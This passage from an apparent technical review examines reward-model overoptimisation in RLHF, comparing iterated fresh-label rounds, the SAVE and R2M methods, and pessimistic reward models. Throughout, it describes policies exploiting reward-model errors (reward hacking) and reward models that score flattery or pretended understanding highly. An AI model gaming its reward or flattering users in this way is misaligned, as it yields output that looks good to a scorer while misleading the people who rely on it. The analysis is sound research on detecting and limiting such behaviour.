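The length tasks suit a fixed reward model, because a network that has learned "shorter is better" from ordinary answers can apply the rule to very short ones. Fresh samples might have helped less on a task with loopholes, because a policy that learns faster also finds the loopholes sooner.

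The condition that Tajwar and colleagues found probably applies to new judgements too, though they didn't test this. Five thousand early labels were enough for Ziegler's style tasks, which required text that GPT-2 could already write, whereas the backflip was far from anything an untrained robot did.

### Four rounds with fresh labels

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) collected new labels as well as new answers in each of four rounds. The latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters judged them in place of human labelers. Wolf and colleagues then trained a much smaller reward model, of 70 million parameters in most runs, and optimised a policy of 410 million parameters against it. They kept the KL penalty very weak, so the policies could exploit the smaller reward model's errors.

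In the first round, the familiar failure occurred when the policy's score from the large model collapsed below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, this no longer happened when each new policy restarted from the original model, however Wolf and colleagues combined the comparisons from different rounds.

They trained reward models on three different sets of comparisons. Using all the comparisons so far gave the best policies. Using a sample from every round, with the total kept at the size of a single round, did somewhat worse, and using only the newest comparisons did slightly worse than that.

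The earlier studies of repeated rounds had no control like the run with only the newest comparisons. In that run, the fourth reward model had no more comparisons than the first and started from the same untrained state. It still guided a policy much further before anything went wrong, so the source of the comparisons must have made a difference. The amount of data also mattered, since training on all the comparisons did best. The newest-only runs were repeated four times, and the others eight times. Wolf and colleagues don't report a run with four times as many comparisons of the original model's answers, which would show how much of the gain from using all the data could have come from extra labels without any new policy.

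Restarting the policy in every round is also a version of McKinney's relearning test, which robots often failed. Wolf's language models passed it, even when the reward model was trained only on answers from an already optimised policy. A likely reason is that the new policy can already write competently, so its first answers are much closer to the labelled ones than a robot flailing on the ground is to a robot running.

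New labels did little to help a policy that had already gone badly wrong. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy exploited its reward model again in the second round and never recovered. Its average score from the large model stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attributed this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become too uniform for further training to change them. The hypothetical Pong agent that repeats a single rally would have the same problem. Starting each round from a mixture of the old and new policies' weights helped on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

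The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some exploitation remained after four. Even in later rounds, the small model's distribution of rewards moved away from the large model's at high divergences. A developer optimising very hard would still need a limit on drift or further labels.

These are small models, and the judge is simulated, so it doesn't tire or change its standards. Wolf and colleagues say that repeated rounds are widespread in industry, but they cite papers such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's from 2022, which are not evidence of what laboratories do in 2026. They credit Bai's group with being the first to use repeated rounds and don't cite the 2017 paper.

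### SAVE: a reward model that learns from its own scores

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, return to something close to the 2017 schedule, in which the reward model changes throughout policy training. Their method, SAVE, does this without new labels from people or from another model. (They don't cite the 2017 paper either.)

The method starts with a 3-billion-parameter reward model already trained on comparisons and adds a second output, the value $V(x)$, which estimates the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt $x$. The policy writes 16 answers per prompt, and $V(x)$ is trained to match their mean score.

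Training then takes 320 steps. At each step the policy writes 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, and the reward model gives every answer a score $R(x,y)$. The program computes

$$a(x,y) = R(x,y) - V(x)$$

and treats answers with a positive $a$ as good and those with a negative $a$ as bad. It drops answers too close to the dividing line. At first an answer must score about 1.1 above or below the value to count, but this margin shrinks to nothing by the middle of training. The program also skips a prompt if all its remaining answers are on one side.

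Next, the reward model trains to score the good answers above $V(x)$ and the bad ones below it, and $V(x)$ adjusts to the new mean. Finally, the updated reward model rescores the same answers, and the policy trains on those scores. The next step begins with new answers from the updated policy.

Wang and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy on six benchmarks of answers with known preferences or correctness. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, for two policies that supplied the answers.

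| Reward model | With Qwen2.5-3B | With Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on old comparisons | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| SAVE with the policy held fixed | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| Full SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |

The gain from 76.0 to 77.3 is the best of six combinations of policy and learning algorithm. The other five ended between 76.4 and 76.8, and the tables don't show the spread over repeated runs. With Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on one preference benchmark fell from 68.4% to 67.5%. The comparison with a fixed policy suggests that using answers from a changing policy adds between 0.3 and 0.8 points, which is a small effect to infer from single results.

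The improved reward model also trained better policies. On AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following test, a language model judges answers against those of a stronger system, and the win rate is adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers. Qwen3-4B scored 50.01% before training and 51.68% after training on the original, fixed reward model. The policy trained alongside SAVE reached 53.28%, and a new policy trained from the start on the finished reward model reached 54.24%. This suggests that a jointly trained reward model can be used to train another policy, which was sometimes not possible with the Atari reward models of 2018.

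### What can improve when nobody is asked

SAVE's labels come from the reward model itself. Part of the reason it still produces gains is that its loss pushes good answers to the same prompt towards a common level. If four answers score above the value, one by 3 points and three by 1, the loss lowers the first and raises the others. An answer with an extremely high score, which is what a policy produces when it exploits a reward model, therefore loses some of its advantage. But the loss would lower a truly outstanding answer just as much.

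Wang and colleagues give an example where this evening out is right. Two correct descriptions of a passage's topic, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", scored 7.469 and 7.719. SAVE counts both as good because both scores are above the value of 5.375, whereas a simpler method that always contrasts the highest score with the lowest would teach the model that the second is better.

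SAVE cannot detect when an answer is on the wrong side of the line. If one answer scores 5 above the value and another scores 5 below, their combined loss is about 0.013 regardless of which is really better, and the next update moves them slightly further apart. A person who preferred the lower one would produce a large correction. If the reward model gives high scores to flattery or pretended understanding, SAVE will continue to do so. Once every answer flatters, flattery no longer separates good answers from bad ones, so the method gets no information about it.

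Wang and colleagues argue theoretically that the policy, by maximising reward, produces the examples on which the reward model most needs training. Their argument assumes, among other things, that policy training increases the reward model's true error and that the loss rises when this error does. The first assumption is plausible, but the second fails for confident mistakes, as the example with the loss of 0.013 shows, and those are the mistakes that new human comparisons would correct. SAVE may well make a reward model more consistent where it is already roughly right, but it isn't a substitute for new human comparisons.

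Language models judged the AlpacaEval answers, and Wang and colleagues say that studies with people would be stronger evidence. If the judging model and the reward model both score a certain style highly, answers that adopt it would appear to improve on both measures.

R2M, the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) by Zixuan Huang and colleagues, gives the reward model an extra input: the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers its network computes while processing text. A small attention module combines them with the reward model's own features. The hidden states change as the policy changes, so the reward can change too, even if the text stays the same.

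Huang and colleagues prove that this lowers an upper bound on the reward model's misalignment if the combined features have a positive "alignment quality". The proof depends mostly on that condition, which amounts to assuming that the hidden states contain useful information about the right reward and that the module has learned to extract it. Even if the condition holds, a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. Hidden states can show that a policy has changed, but not whether people would like the result.

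Wang and colleagues compared R2M with their own method and found that R2M raised Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 51.68% to 52.00%. On a harder set of instructions, the same model's win rate rose from 30.2% to 32.6%, while the smaller policy's fell from 2.2% to 1.9%.

### Pessimism as an alternative to new labels

If overestimates are what a policy exploits, a developer could try to remove them in advance. A pessimistic reward model gives low scores wherever its data leave room for doubt. The argument for it follows from the three-part split used for Pong. If the model never overrates the policy it produces, the last part can't be positive, and

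$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)$$

The trained policy then falls short of the best policy by at most the amount the model underrates the best policy. The comparisons need to cover good behaviour well, but not every behaviour a policy might find. Song and colleagues cite earlier work that proves a guarantee of this kind, but its algorithm needs too much computation to run on language models.

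*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a more practical version, PET, which fine-tunes an ordinary reward model to be pessimistic. The experiment most relevant to fixed data removes the KL penalty. Without the penalty, policies trained on the ordinary reward model were vulnerable to reward exploitation. Policies trained on the pessimistic model did better without the penalty than with it, and performed well even when they diverged far from the starting model.

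This seriously challenges the view that fixed comparisons can't support strong optimisation. Stiennon's policies got worse as their penalty weakened, and Tang, Guo and colleagues saw the same decline as policies moved further from their starting point. PET's result suggests that this distance is harmless if the reward model doesn't overrate the outputs found there. However, one successful method doesn't establish that pessimism will prevent every exploit. The fine-tuning has to find the overestimates before the policy does, and it uses the same human judgements as the ordinary reward model.

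Pessimism also can't make up for good behaviour missing from the comparisons. In the invented Pong example, a pessimistic model would remove the rally bonus, but a won point would still be worth only 0.1, so an agent that wins four of every five points would keep rallying. The problem is worse for the backflip, because a reward model that scores unfamiliar behaviour lower gives an untrained robot less reason to attempt a flip, and raters may never see one.
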